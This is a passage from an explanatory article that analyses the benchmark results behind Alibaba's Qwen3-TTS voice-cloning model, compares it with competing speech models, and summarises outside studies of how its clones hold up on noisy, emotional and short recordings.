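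It also left out speaker similarity (SIM), which matters more because a system can trade some likeness to the speaker for accuracy. When the CosyVoice team used reinforcement learning on its larger model, the English error rate fell from 2.21% to 1.45%, but SIM also fell, from 0.720 to 0.695. *Raon-OpenTTS* (2026), which presents a competing model, ranks Qwen3-TTS first on word errors but its own model first among open models on similarity.

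The cloning method also affects both scores. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) reports an English error rate of 1.65% and a SIM of 0.692 with embedding-only cloning, and 1.90% and 0.738 with in-context cloning. Alibaba used the lower error rate for MiniMax, which was fair, but it doesn't say which of Qwen's two cloning modes it tested.

### Ten languages

MiniMax also created the multilingual test that Alibaba used. It has 100 sentences per language, and each system reads half of them in a cloned male voice and half in a cloned female voice. Alibaba copied the results for MiniMax and the speech company ElevenLabs from MiniMax's paper. Those results date from May 2025, and the ElevenLabs model tested was Multilingual v2.

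This table compares those results with the released 12Hz 1.7B Base model:

| Language | WER: Qwen | WER: MiniMax | WER: ElevenLabs | SIM: Qwen | SIM: MiniMax | SIM: ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | **0.93** | 2.25 | 16.03 | **0.799** | 0.780 | 0.677 |
| English | **0.93** | 2.16 | 2.34 | **0.775** | 0.756 | 0.613 |
| German | 1.24 | 1.91 | **0.57** | **0.775** | 0.733 | 0.614 |
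| Italian | **0.95** | 1.54 | 1.74 | **0.817** | 0.699 | 0.579 |
| Portuguese | 1.53 | 1.88 | **1.33** | **0.817** | 0.805 | 0.711 |
| Spanish | 1.13 | **1.03** | 1.08 | **0.814** | 0.762 | 0.615 |
| Japanese | 3.82 | **3.52** | 10.65 | **0.788** | 0.776 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 1.755 | **1.747** | 1.865 | **0.799** | 0.776 | 0.700 |
| French | **2.86** | 4.10 | 5.22 | **0.714** | 0.628 | 0.535 |
| Russian | **3.21** | 4.28 | 3.88 | **0.792** | 0.761 | 0.676 |

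Alibaba claims the lowest error rate in six of the ten languages. That count includes every language in which any of four Qwen models came first. The 12Hz 1.7B model on its own came first in five.

The sixth win, in Korean, is practically a tie, with the smaller 12Hz model at 1.741% and MiniMax at 1.747%. If the sentences average ten words, one misheard word changes the result by 0.1 percentage points. By the same estimate, Spanish is also nearly a tie, while ElevenLabs' lead in German is about seven words.

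The similarity claim is stronger. The 12Hz 1.7B model beats both competitors in every language, and its lead over MiniMax ranges from 0.012 in Portuguese and Japanese to 0.118 in Italian. None of the other three Qwen models does this. The 12Hz 0.6B model loses to MiniMax in Portuguese, and the unreleased 25Hz 1.7B model loses in Portuguese, Spanish and Russian. The main weakness is the small sample of 20 speakers, two per language.

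Alibaba Cloud gives an average word error rate of 1.835% and an average similarity score of 0.789, which are both correct for the 12Hz 1.7B model. MiniMax averages 2.44% and 0.748, and ElevenLabs averages 4.47% and 0.646. Much of ElevenLabs' error rate comes from very poor results in Chinese and Japanese, but Qwen's error rate is still lower without those two languages, at 1.70% compared with 2.25% for ElevenLabs.

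The smaller 12Hz model averages 2.39%, about the same as MiniMax. Japanese is its weak point, with an error rate of 6.40%.

Qwen made a copying mistake on the project page, where the Korean error rates for both 25Hz models repeat the French ones. The technical report has different Korean rates, 2.458% and 2.695%.

### Cloning from one language into another

Alibaba tested voice cloning across languages, which a film dubber might use to make a Chinese actor speak Korean. It used part of CV3-Eval, the harder test from the CosyVoice team. The reference clip is in one language and the new text in another, with 12 combinations of Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean.

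Each cell gives the error rate of Qwen's 12Hz 1.7B Base model first and that of CosyVoice 3 second:

| Language of the clip | Into Chinese | Into English | Into Japanese | Into Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | – | **2.77** / 2.98 | 8.40 / **7.08** | **4.82** / 14.4 |
| English | **4.77** / 5.09 | – | 7.21 / **6.80** | **5.14** / 5.87 |
| Japanese | 3.43 / **3.05** | **3.04** / 4.20 | – | **5.59** / 7.92 |
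| Korean | 1.08 / **1.06** | **3.09** / 4.19 | **3.67** / 3.93 | – |

Qwen wins eight of the 12 pairs, including all six into English and Korean. CosyVoice 3 wins from Japanese and Korean into Chinese, and from Chinese and English into Japanese.

Alibaba highlights Chinese to Korean, where Qwen's error rate is about 66% lower than CosyVoice 3's. The figure is correct, but the gap is unusually large because CosyVoice 3 does far worse on this pair than on any other. Qwen's 4.82% is close to its other Korean results. Over all 12 pairs, Qwen averages 4.4% and CosyVoice 3 averages 5.5%. Without Chinese to Korean, Qwen's average is still 4.4%, but CosyVoice 3's falls to 4.7%.

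Alibaba says this test measures whether the model can "preserve speaker identity across language barriers", and it credits the model with less "accent drift". But it reports only error rates, so a clone that pronounced every Korean word correctly in a stranger's voice would get a perfect score. MiniMax did publish similarity scores for its own cross-lingual test. When a Chinese speaker's clone spoke French, SIM was only 0.586 or 0.645, depending on the cloning method, and the method with the higher SIM made more word errors.

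### A preset voice against GPT-4o

Alibaba also tested its fine-tuned preset voices. The Aiden voice read MiniMax's multilingual sentences, and Alibaba compared it with the Ballad voice of GPT-4o Audio Preview, an OpenAI model that can hold spoken conversations. Lower is better:

| Language | Qwen 12Hz 1.7B CustomVoice | Qwen 12Hz 0.6B CustomVoice | GPT-4o Audio Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | **0.90** | 0.94 | 3.52 |
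| English | **0.90** | 1.19 | 2.20 |
| German | **1.06** | 2.72 | 1.16 |
| Italian | 1.36 | 2.55 | **1.19** |
| Portuguese | 2.68 | 3.22 | **1.50** |
| Spanish | 1.33 | **1.15** | 4.00 |
| Japanese | **4.92** | 6.88 | 5.00 |
| Korean | **1.74** | 3.05 | 2.76 |
| French | 3.78 | 3.84 | **3.61** |
| Russian | **4.73** | 5.81 | 5.25 |
| **Average** | **2.34** | 3.14 | 3.02 |

Alibaba says Qwen3-TTS beats GPT-4o in seven of ten languages, and the released 1.7B model does. But Alibaba's example of "remarkably better intelligibility", a Japanese error rate of 3.88% against GPT-4o's 5.00%, comes from the unreleased 25Hz 0.6B model. The released 1.7B model's error rate was 4.92%, hardly better than GPT-4o's.

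The released 0.6B model comes first in only three languages, and its average error rate is slightly higher than GPT-4o's. Users who need German, Italian or Korean have a good reason to choose the larger of the two sizes.

Alibaba's own tables cast some doubt on its claim that the Aiden voice transfers to all ten languages "without degradation in stability". On the same sentences, the 1.7B Base model had an average error rate of 1.83% with cloned voices, while CustomVoice averaged 2.34% with Aiden. The increase was largest in Russian, from 3.21% to 4.73%, and Portuguese, from 1.53% to 2.68%. This isn't a clean comparison, because Base cloned speakers of each language, while Aiden is an American voice and may have a foreign accent that causes recognition errors.

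### Ten minutes at a time

For long passages, Alibaba used its own collection of 100 texts in Chinese and English. It compared two Qwen models using the Aiden voice with three open models from other developers:

| Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 25Hz 1.7B CustomVoice (unreleased) | **1.517** | **1.225** |
| Qwen 12Hz 1.7B CustomVoice | 2.356 | 2.812 |
| VibeVoice | 22.619 | 1.780 |
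| VoxCPM | 4.835 | 7.474 |
| Higgs-Audio-v2 | 5.505 | 6.917 |

The unreleased model has the best scores. Of the models people can use, Qwen's is the best in Chinese, but VibeVoice makes about a third fewer errors in English. VibeVoice does so poorly in Chinese that Qwen is still the safer choice for someone who needs both languages.

The technical report is also inconsistent about the winning scores. The text lists the 25Hz model's scores as 1.533% in Chinese and 1.571% in English, while the table lists 1.517% and 1.225%. The English figure in the text is more than a quarter higher than the one in the table, so the two probably come from different runs or versions of the model. The ranking is the same with either pair.

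The length of the recordings is also unclear. Alibaba describes them as "exceeding 10 minutes in duration", but also says the texts have 200 to 2,000 words. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, the paper on Alibaba's newer model, lists English test passages that average 358 words and last about 125 seconds. At that pace, a 200-word text takes just over a minute, and a ten-minute recording needs about 1,700 words. The Chinese passages average 630 characters and 142 seconds. If Alibaba counted Chinese characters as words, even its longest Chinese text would last only about seven and a half minutes at that pace.

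Qwen's published test settings limit every output to 2,048 tokens, which would be about 164 seconds of audio for the 12Hz models. A ten-minute recording cut off at that point would miss most of its text, and the error rate would be far above 3%. Alibaba must therefore have used a higher limit for the longest texts, generated them in pieces, or tested mostly short ones.

Alibaba transcribed the recordings with Qwen3-ASR, its own speech recogniser, because of its accuracy on long audio. That may have been sensible, but a second recogniser would have shown whether the result depended on Qwen3-ASR. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* reports a later Alibaba test with passages of up to about three minutes, in which the released Base model had error rates of 2.84% in Chinese and 4.81% in English.

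Alibaba's explanations for the two branches' results are also hard to reconcile. The 12Hz models did better on the short Seed-TTS sentences, and Alibaba suggested that their longer time steps help the model keep track of long-term dependencies. If that were the main reason, the 12Hz model should have an even larger advantage in long passages. But the 25Hz model did better there, which Alibaba attributed to its semantic tokens. Alibaba ran no experiment to test either explanation.

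### Following instructions

Huang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *InstructTTSEval*, built the test that Alibaba used for voice design and style control. They collected 2,000 expressive clips, mostly from films and television, half in English and half in Chinese. Gemini, Google's AI model, described how each person spoke. These descriptions became three kinds of instruction:

- **Acoustic-Parameter Specification (APS)** lists 12 properties, including pitch, speed, age and emotion. One example asks for a high female pitch that rises sharply and speech that "rapidly accelerates with panic".
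- **Descriptive-Style Directive (DSD)** puts the same kind of information into ordinary prose and leaves some properties out.
- **Role-Play (RP)** gives only a character or situation, such as someone describing an accident to the emergency services. The system has to work out how that person would sound.

Alibaba uses the abbreviations but explains them wrongly. For example, it calls RP "Response Precision", which doesn't show that RP is the acting test.

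Gemini also marks each recording true if the main features of the voice fit the instruction, or false if an important one clearly conflicts. The score is the percentage of recordings marked true.

| System | English APS | English DSD | English RP | Chinese APS | Chinese DSD | Chinese RP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fixed voice* | | | | | | | |
| Gemini Flash | 92.3 | 93.8 | 80.1 | 88.2 | 90.9 | 77.3 | 87.1 |
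| Gemini Pro | 87.6 | 86.0 | 67.2 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 75.5 | 82.6 |
| Qwen 25Hz 1.7B CustomVoice (unreleased) | 79.0 | 82.8 | 69.3 | 83.1 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen 12Hz 1.7B CustomVoice | 77.3 | 77.1 | 63.7 | 83.0 | 77.8 | 61.2 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o mini TTS | 76.4 | 74.3 | 54.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 46.0 | 59.8 |
| *New voice from a description* | | | | | | | |
| Qwen 12Hz 1.7B VoiceDesign | 82.9 | 82.4 | 68.4 | 85.2 | 81.1 | 65.1 | 77.5 |
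| MiMo-Audio-7B | 80.6 | 77.6 | 59.5 | 75.7 | 74.3 | 61.5 | 71.5 |
| *Original film and TV clips* | 96.2 | 89.4 | 67.2 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 69.8 | 83.4 |

Gemini leads clearly. Both Gemini models beat the released CustomVoice model on all six scores, and Alibaba acknowledges them as "a strong upper bound".

Alibaba Cloud's announcement combines results from different models in one paragraph. It gives 75.4% for a model it calls Qwen3-TTS-Instruct, but that is the average of the unreleased 25Hz model. The released 12Hz model averages 73.4%. The same paragraph gives an average error rate of 2.34% across languages and long-speech error rates of 2.36% and 2.81%, all from the released 12Hz model.

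Alibaba also claims that Qwen3-TTS significantly beats GPT-4o mini TTS on every measure. In Chinese, the lead is large. The APS gap, which Alibaba reports as "+28%", is 28 percentage points, or about 50% in relative terms. In English, the released model leads by only 0.9 points on APS and 2.8 on DSD. With 1,000 instructions, each of these scores has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the only convincing lead in English is the nine-point one in role-play.

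The results support the voice-design claim more strongly. VoiceDesign has the highest score of any open model in all six columns. The commercial service Hume, which Huang and colleagues tested only in English, is level with VoiceDesign on APS (83.0) but well behind it on DSD (75.3) and RP (54.3). Alibaba Cloud also says VoiceDesign beat MiniMax's voice-design model on this benchmark in instruction following and expressiveness. But the technical report has no score for that model, and the benchmark doesn't measure expressiveness separately.

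The scores depend on how accurately Gemini judges the recordings. Huang and colleagues compared Gemini's judgments with the majority vote of three people on 300 pairs of recordings and instructions. Half the pairs were deliberate mismatches, so random answers would agree about half the time. Gemini agreed with the majority on 87% of the APS pairs, 79% of the DSD pairs and 71% of the RP pairs.

Gemini, the judge in these tests, may also score Google's voices too highly. It rated Gemini Flash above the original actors, even though the instructions were based on the actors' performances, and Huang and colleagues warn that language models tend to rate their own output too highly. Google's lead over Qwen may therefore be smaller than it looks. This bias doesn't affect comparisons between Qwen and GPT-4o mini TTS, but Alibaba took its rivals' scores from the 2025 paper and doesn't say whether it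 used the same version of Gemini to judge its own models.

Other studies have found similar weaknesses. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally detects emotion in speech that has none. In Alibaba's later work on *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, the same model's judgments matched people's on 70% of simple instructions but only 57% of the individual criteria for complex ones. Reviewers judged about a third of the disputed criteria ambiguous, so the human answers weren't a perfect standard either.

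### No test with human listeners

In the abstract of its technical report, Alibaba claims state-of-the-art results on "diverse objective and subjective" benchmarks, and gives the multilingual test, InstructTTSEval and its own long-speech test as examples. In speech research, a subjective test normally has people listen to speech and rate it. Speech recognisers, an embedding network and Gemini produced all the scores on these three benchmarks, and the report contains no listening test.

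This leaves the claim of "human-like quality" without direct evidence. The word error rate (WER) doesn't measure how natural speech sounds, so a flat reading and a lively one get the same score if the recogniser transcribes both correctly. It also counts all words equally, so leaving "not" out of "do not take these tablets together" is one error, the same as leaving out "these". And an average of 1% can mean either one slip in every hundred words or one sentence in a hundred that is complete nonsense, a difference that would matter a great deal to an audiobook publisher.

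Similarity (SIM) compares one summary vector per recording, so it can't measure whether a clone pauses in the right places or stresses the right word. Clones can also score higher than real recordings of the same speaker. In the Seed-TTS test, two real English recordings of the same speaker have an average SIM of about 0.73, but the Seed-TTS model's clones score 0.762, probably because they also copy the microphone and room of the reference clip.

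Which model scores higher can also depend on the network used to measure similarity. In the English tests for *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, LongCat-AudioDiT beat Alibaba's newer model by 0.786 to 0.762 with a network based on WavLM, but lost by 0.771 to 0.815 with ERes2Net.

Human listeners sometimes prefer the model with worse automatic scores. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) compared two ElevenLabs models and found that Flash v2.5 did better on most automatic measures, but people preferred v3, especially when the test asked for a particular emotion.

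While developing *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, Alibaba's speech researchers later found that lowering the error rate "consistently comes at the expense of speech naturalness and expressiveness". They accepted an error rate of 1.54% on the English Seed-TTS test, higher than Qwen3-TTS's 1.24%.

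## How well do the clones hold up outside clean recordings?

In Alibaba's cloning tests, most reference clips came from people reading aloud. Users may only have a recording of a meeting, a phone call or a film, where the speaker is far from the microphone, upset or surrounded by noise. Three outside studies from 2026 tested Qwen3-TTS on such recordings. Its clones usually stay intelligible, but they reproduce timing and emotion less well. The output occasionally fails completely, and this is much more likely with short clips that have faulty transcripts.

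### Four kinds of English speech

Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, took one hour of English speech from each of four collections:

- **LibriSpeech:** audiobook readings
- **AMI:** unscripted meetings, recorded from a distance
- **IEMOCAP:** actors performing emotional dialogue
- **ATCO2:** noisy air-traffic-control radio, full of jargon

They ran the 1.7B Base model in both cloning modes and compared it with three other open models, Chatterbox, XTTS-v2 and F5-TTS. For the main results, the reference clip was a different utterance from the one the models had to speak. The researchers had a real recording of each target text but didn't give it to the models, so the models could not copy its rhythm, just as they couldn't when someone clones a voice to say something new.

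The researchers then scored how closely each clone matched the real recording in four areas. "Speaker" covers the sound of the voice, "prosody" covers timing, "pitch" covers its level and movement, and "intelligibility" covers both word errors and sound quality. The overall score is the average of the four, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| System | Audiobooks | Meetings | Emotion | Radio | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
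| Qwen, in-context | 49.8 | 36.0 | 28.0 | 19.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen, embedding-only | 47.9 | 36.8 | **30.3** | **22.4** | **34.3** |
| Chatterbox | **51.9** | 28.1 | 27.4 | 20.0 | 31.9 |
| XTTS-v2 | 47.4 | **40.9** | 12.9 | 11.6 | 28.2 |
| F5-TTS | 20.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 18.5 | 21.1 |

The type of recording explains 63% of the variance in these scores, while the choice of system explains 15%. About two thirds of that 15% comes from F5-TTS, because the other systems have similar averages. The split depends on which collections and systems the researchers chose, but every system except F5-TTS scored less than half as high on radio as on audiobooks.

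The remaining 22% reflects systems that do well on some recordings and badly on others. XTTS-v2 had the highest score on meetings and the lowest on emotional speech and radio, where it often produced words that were not in the text.

The score measures agreement with the original, so a low score does not always mean bad speech. A clean-sounding clone of a crackling radio message loses points for the missing crackle. The average intelligibility score fell from 55.2 on audiobooks to 14.7 on radio, but some of the radio clones may have been easier to understand than the originals.

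### Why the score and the listeners disagree

Each measure in the score starts as an agreement *A* between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the clone matches the real recording within a set tolerance. The researchers convert it with

*r* = 1 − (1 − *A*)²

They average the *r* values within each area, apply the same formula to that average, and then average the four areas. If every measure had an agreement of 0.1, *r* would be 0.19, each area would score 0.34 and the overall score would be 34, about what Qwen3-TTS gets. An agreement of 0.2 on every measure would give 59. The scores are therefore useful for comparing systems but should not be read as percentages.

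The published formula bunches scores together as systems approach human quality, although Baroudi and colleagues say the double conversion prevents this. Agreements of 0.8 and 0.9 become 99.8 and 99.99, so the formula would hardly separate two very good systems. This matters less for the present results, which are mostly far from the top.

More seriously, the overall score does not predict which clones convince people. In a listening test on the meeting recordings, people mistook Qwen's clones for the real speaker far more often than the other models' clones, yet the score put XTTS-v2 first on the same material. Across the five systems, the rank correlation between overall score and how often clones fooled listeners was only 0.20, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. It was −0.70 for speaker similarity and 0.90 for intelligibility. These figures are only suggestive, because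 with five systems a correlation at least as strong as 0.90 in either direction arises by chance about one time in twelve. Still, F5-TTS had the highest speaker-similarity score on the meeting recordings and the least convincing clones.

XTTS-v2 came first because its voice and timing matched the originals well, and the score gives those areas the same weight as intelligibility. The score also doesn't measure emotion, so a clone can read an angry line flatly without directly losing points for it. The researchers dropped five of their original 18 measures, including the one for emotion and two for loudness, because those five barely tracked listeners' choices.

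### What each cloning mode copies

The four areas show a clearer difference between Qwen's two modes than the overall score does. Each cell gives in-context cloning first and embedding-only cloning second:

| Recording | Speaker | Prosody | Pitch | Intelligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | **80.2** / 61.5 | 33.2 / **42.4** | **21.7** / 20.4 | 64.0 / **67.1** |
| Meetings | **52.2** / 43.6 | 15.7 / **23.7** | 25.2 / **26.6** | 50.8 / **53.3** |
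| Emotion | 32.9 / **34.5** | 25.9 / **37.2** | **15.0** / 11.7 | **38.2** / 37.7 |
| Radio | 31.6 / **34.4** | 21.5 / **24.1** | 10.6 / **15.0** | 15.4 / **15.9** |

On clean audiobook clips, in-context cloning copies the voice much better, but its advantage shrinks on meetings and disappears on emotional speech and radio. Detailed codes evidently help less when the clip is noisy or very short.

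Embedding-only cloning comes closer to the real timing on all four types of recording. In-context cloning takes its pace from the reference clip, and a person may well say the next sentence faster or slower. After the researchers dropped the weak measures, their prosody score contained only the total length of the clip and the share of it that contains speech, so the test doesn't show which mode copies intonation better. Alibaba uses "prosody" differently, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict its claim that in-context cloning preserves prosody better.

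Intelligibility is Qwen's clearest strength. One of its modes scores highest on every type of recording except radio, where Chatterbox leads by one point. A Qwen mode also has the best pitch score on every type, although its lead on radio is only 0.2 points. Pitch scores are low for all the systems. Qwen's clones have about the right pitch range for men and for women, but each clone's pitch drifts from that of the person it should sound like.

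Prosody is Qwen3-TTS's main weakness. Chatterbox or XTTS-v2 came closer to the real timing on audiobooks, meetings and radio, often by a wide margin. This would be more noticeable in film dubbing, where speech has to fit an actor's lips, than in an audiobook.

### One wrong word in the transcript

Baroudi and colleagues also tested in-context cloning with a mistake in the transcript. They replaced one word in the middle of each transcript with an unrelated word and left the audio unchanged. The share of clips flagged for hallucination rose from 0.8% to 21.2% on emotional speech and from 1.6% to 15.2% on radio, but stayed below 1.5% on audiobooks and meetings.

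The length of the transcript explains most of this difference. Emotional and radio transcripts averaged 11 and 12 words, compared with 34 for audiobooks and 84 for meetings. One wrong word in a three-word transcript led to flags on 65% of clips, but that fell below 20% for transcripts longer than eight words. A small change to a word, such as a misspelling, led to flags on 33% of clips with three-word transcripts.

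The wrong word itself turned up in the new speech in 7% of clips, nearly always in the first third. In 57% of the clips where it appeared, it was the first word. For example, if the speaker says "we waited an hour for the bus home" but the transcript has "bicycle" in place of "bus", the model may treat "bicycle" as not yet spoken and say it before the new sentence, "the train leaves at nine".

Speech recognisers make mistakes similar to putting random words into a transcript, especially with noisy audio. The advertised three seconds of speech hold perhaps six to ten words, so even one mistake can matter, and the transcript of such a short clip is worth checking by ear.

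### How reliable are the hallucination figures?

The researchers used only length to detect hallucinations, flagging any clip that lasted more than one second per word or was more than 50% longer than the real recording. For example, "the train leaves at nine from platform two" has eight words. If the real recording lasts 2.5 seconds, the limits are 8 seconds and 3.75 seconds, so any clip over 3.75 seconds is flagged. This check takes little computation and catches repeated and invented words, but it can also flag a slow reading and will usually miss skipped words.

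Two of the researchers then checked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged clips. About 54 of the flagged clips contained real hallucinations, as did three of the unflagged ones. They concluded that the rule overcounts. It does when the flagged rate is high. If those proportions hold generally, the true rate for a flagged share *f* is roughly

0.54 *f* + 0.03 (1 − *f*)

This turns the 21.2% failure rate on emotional speech into about 14%, and the 65% rate for three-word transcripts into about 36%, both of which are still serious.

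At low rates, the missed cases outweigh the false alarms. In the main test, the rule flagged 4.1% of in-context clips and 2.5% of embedding-only clips, which the formula turns into about 5% and 4%. Three cases in a hundred are too few for a precise estimate, but the reported advantage of embedding-only cloning with correct transcripts may be smaller than it looks. (The transcript experiment found a rate of only 1.1% for in-context cloning with correct transcripts, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.)

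### How much audio a clone needs

Longer reference clips also make better clones. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open voice-cloning models, including Qwen3-TTS, with 204 speakers. Across these models, similarity to the speaker rose quickly as the clip grew from a few seconds to about 8 to 12 seconds. Audio beyond that helped much less, although some of the stronger models kept improving.

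The three seconds that Alibaba says is enough is therefore best understood as a minimum. A ten-second clip should give a closer copy of the voice, and because it holds some 25 to 30 words, one mistake in the transcript does less damage. Qwen's documentation also suggests using five to ten seconds if a clone sounds poor.

### Accents and other languages

Qwen3-TTS seems to handle accented reference clips well. Jin and colleagues cloned the voices of 40 English speakers with 12 accents from clean recordings. The average word error rate (WER) was between 1% and 3% for every accent, and speaker similarity (SIM) ranged from 0.59 to 0.71. Across all 40 speakers, Qwen3-TTS had the highest average similarity of the 18 models, at 0.62. Four of the accents had only one speaker each, so small differences between accents aren't reliable.

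A program that labels emotions gave the clone and the real recording the same label for 91% of American clips but only 61% of Indian ones. Every model in the study scored between 54% and 65% with the Indian speakers. The labelling program is a more likely cause of the gap than the cloning, since Qwen's clones of Indian and American speakers had the same similarity score, 0.61.

In Mandarin, Qwen had the lowest error rate of the 18 models, at 13%. This isn't comparable with the rate of less than 1% in Alibaba's test, because Jin and colleagues used a different recogniser and counted whole words where Alibaba counted characters.

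The study also tested cloning between languages, using 13 Mandarin speakers who had recorded sentences in both Mandarin and English. When Qwen used English clips to speak Mandarin, its error rate was 4%, by far the lowest in the test. When it used Mandarin clips to speak English, the rate was a more worrying 20%, while several weaker models had rates of 7% or 8%. The 20% figure has an unusually large margin of error of plus or minus 11 percentage points.

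A single speaker could explain both the average error rate and its margin of error. If twelve of the 13 speakers had an error rate of 7%, the last would need a rate of about 176% to bring the average to 20%, and the margin of error would be close to the published one. Error rates can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. The model may have worked normally for nearly everyone and added many extra words for one speaker.

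### Why one test found a 79% error rate

A larger failure of this kind appears in *Raon-OpenTTS*, where the developers of a competing model tested eight systems on 6,000 pairs of clips and texts. They sorted the clips into four groups. "Clean" clips are studio-like readings, "noisy" ones have background noise or echo, "wild" ones come from unscripted conversations, and "expressive" ones contain acted emotion. The table gives word error rates in percent:

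| Model | Clean | Noisy | Wild | Expressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raon-OpenTTS-1B | **1.44** | 3.51 | **5.61** | 2.77 |
| Raon-OpenTTS-0.3B | 1.57 | 4.03 | 5.83 | **2.53** |
| CosyVoice 3 | 2.53 | 3.69 | 8.31 | 5.49 |
| VoxCPM | 2.24 | **3.42** | 43.83 | 2.66 |
| CosyVoice 2 | 2.59 | 4.39 | 49.73 | 3.66 |
| MaskGCT | 3.39 | 5.56 | 28.00 | 6.44 |
| **Qwen3-TTS** | 3.38 | 4.60 | 79.14 | 5.81 |
| F5-TTS | 2.17 | 3.82 | 136.03 | 3.46 |

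Qwen3-TTS ranks seventh of eight in every column, although the same developers found that it made the fewest word errors on the Seed-TTS test. That lead does not carry over to other collections, even clean ones.

The 79% comes from the AMI meetings, half recorded with headsets and half with distant microphones. Baroudi and colleagues found Qwen the most intelligible system on the same collection. The most likely explanation for the different results is clip length. Baroudi's reference transcripts for the meetings averaged 84 words, while the Raon developers sampled single utterances, which in a meeting are often just a few words. The Raon developers used each model's default settings, which for Qwen means in-context cloning. They noticed many faulty transcripts among the distant-microphone recordings and removed them, but they don't mention checking the headset transcripts.

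A 79% error rate could come from a few very bad clips rather than from four out of five words being wrong in every clip. Suppose the 1,000 texts had ten words each. Raising the error rate from 8% to 79% would then take 7,100 extra errors. A clip that babbles on until it reaches the 164-second limit in Qwen's published test settings could contain 400 words, so eighteen such clips would be enough. Listeners who rated a small sample found Qwen's wild clips only slightly less natural than the winning model's, which fits this explanation.

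A few runaway clips can't fully explain the failure, though, because Qwen's speaker similarity fell from 0.684 on clean clips to 0.528 on wild ones, while CosyVoice 3's fell only from 0.678 to 0.618. CosyVoice 3 also kept its error rate to 8.31% on the same meeting clips, so the failure isn't unavoidable with such recordings. Nobody has yet repeated the test with Qwen's embedding-only mode, which would show whether the transcripts were the cause.

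### Noise, difficult text and phone lines

Background noise in the reference clip is less of a problem than other voices. Jin and colleagues added noise from places such as cafeterias, cars and kitchens to clips, at a tenth of the speech's power. About half of the 18 models made hardly any more word errors, though many copied the voice less accurately. When a second person talked in the clip, every model copied the voice less accurately, and the copies got worse as that person got louder. It is therefore better to choose a passage where nobody else talks, even if it has more background noise.

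Most models' error rates also rose when the study used passages full of web addresses, timestamps and scientific notation. Some of these errors may come from the scoring. The program ignored punctuation and capitalisation when comparing texts, but a recogniser can write a correctly spoken date or number in several ways.

The Raon developers ran a more direct test of difficult English, which Alibaba left out of its own results. Qwen's error rate was 7.89% on a set of complex sentences from CV3-Eval, compared with 4.52% on the ordinary set. On the complex sentences, Qwen did better than the smaller CosyVoice 3 model (10.77%), the only size the developers could download, but worse than Raon (6.15%). Qwen's similarity score on those sentences was 0.666, well below CosyVoice 3's 0.740.

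Long text made all 18 models in RVCBench less accurate, which agrees with Alibaba's own results for long English passages. RVCBench used only 20 long passages, lasting up to about four minutes.

Cloned speech may be sent over a phone line or through a messaging app. Jin and colleagues compressed generated clips with three common audio formats and also simulated a telephone channel. Every model's speech lost intelligibility and detail, and the telephone channel changed the sound most. Real voices also lose detail over the phone, so this problem isn't specific to clones.

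### Choosing a cloning mode

These results lead to fairly simple advice, most of which Baroudi and colleagues give themselves:

- **Use in-context cloning** for a clean clip with a checked transcript of more than ten words, especially if the voice has to sound as close as possible to the original.
- **Use embedding-only cloning** for clips that are very short, noisy or hard to transcribe, and for work where timing matters most.

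A developer who generates many clips can also catch most runaway output automatically, without needing a real recording. The program can count the words in the text and regenerate any clip that lasts more than one second per word. Very short texts need a higher limit, since a slow "yes" followed by a pause can exceed one second.

Neither mode is good at everything, and the type of recording affects quality more than the choice between the better models. Baroudi and colleagues therefore recommend a small trial with the kind of speech a user needs. For example, a call centre could clone a few employees' voices from real calls and have people listen to the results before comparing more benchmark results.

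## How does it compare with other speech models released in 2026?

During 2026, newer open models overtook Qwen3-TTS in speaker likeness and number of languages, but it still makes few word errors in the ten languages it supports. Alibaba has also launched a stronger model, available only through its cloud service.

### Later models and their licences

Fish Audio S2 is the model most closely related to Qwen3-TTS. *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large network that predicts the first code of each step and a small one that predicts the rest. The large network started out as Qwen3-4B, one of Alibaba's text models. The company Fish Audio trained it on more than ten million hours of audio, about twice as much as Alibaba reports for Qwen3-TTS.

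VoxCPM2, from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, predicts continuous vectors instead of codes. *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (Zhou, Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model for cloning and voice design. The model also follows style instructions when speaking in a cloned voice, which Qwen3-TTS has no documented way to do.

The American company Zyphra built ZONOS3-Mini for laptops and phones. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) says the model has 886 million parameters but uses only about 100 million of them at each step.

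Two large Chinese companies followed late in the year. Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, released a family of speech models with cloning and voice design, according to TechNode's *Ant Group open-sources Ming-3.0* (2026). ByteDance launched a model that clones a voice from a few seconds of audio. TechNode's *ByteDance launches Seed TTS 3.0 with more than 1,000 voices* (2026) describes it as a service on ByteDance's cloud platform, Volcano Engine.

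| Model | Month in 2026 | Weights and licence | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | January | Public, Apache 2.0 | 10 |
| Fish Audio S2 | March | Public, described as open source | About 80 in training |
| VoxCPM2 | June | Public, Apache 2.0 | 30 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | July | Cloud service only | 16 |
| Ming-3.0 | October | Public, described as open source | No figure given |
| ZONOS3-Mini | October or later | Public, described as open source | 35 tested |
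| Seed TTS 3.0 | December | Cloud service only | Over 100 |

Speech companies use "open source" loosely, and public weights don't always come with permission for commercial use. VoxCPM2 has the same permissive licence terms as Qwen3-TTS. A business should check the licence before using any of the other three open models.

### Copied scores and new tests

Later papers often list results for Qwen3-TTS that don't come from new tests. Both *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* and *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* repeat Alibaba's error rates on the Seed-TTS test, 0.77% in Chinese and 1.24% in English, so they don't independently confirm those figures.

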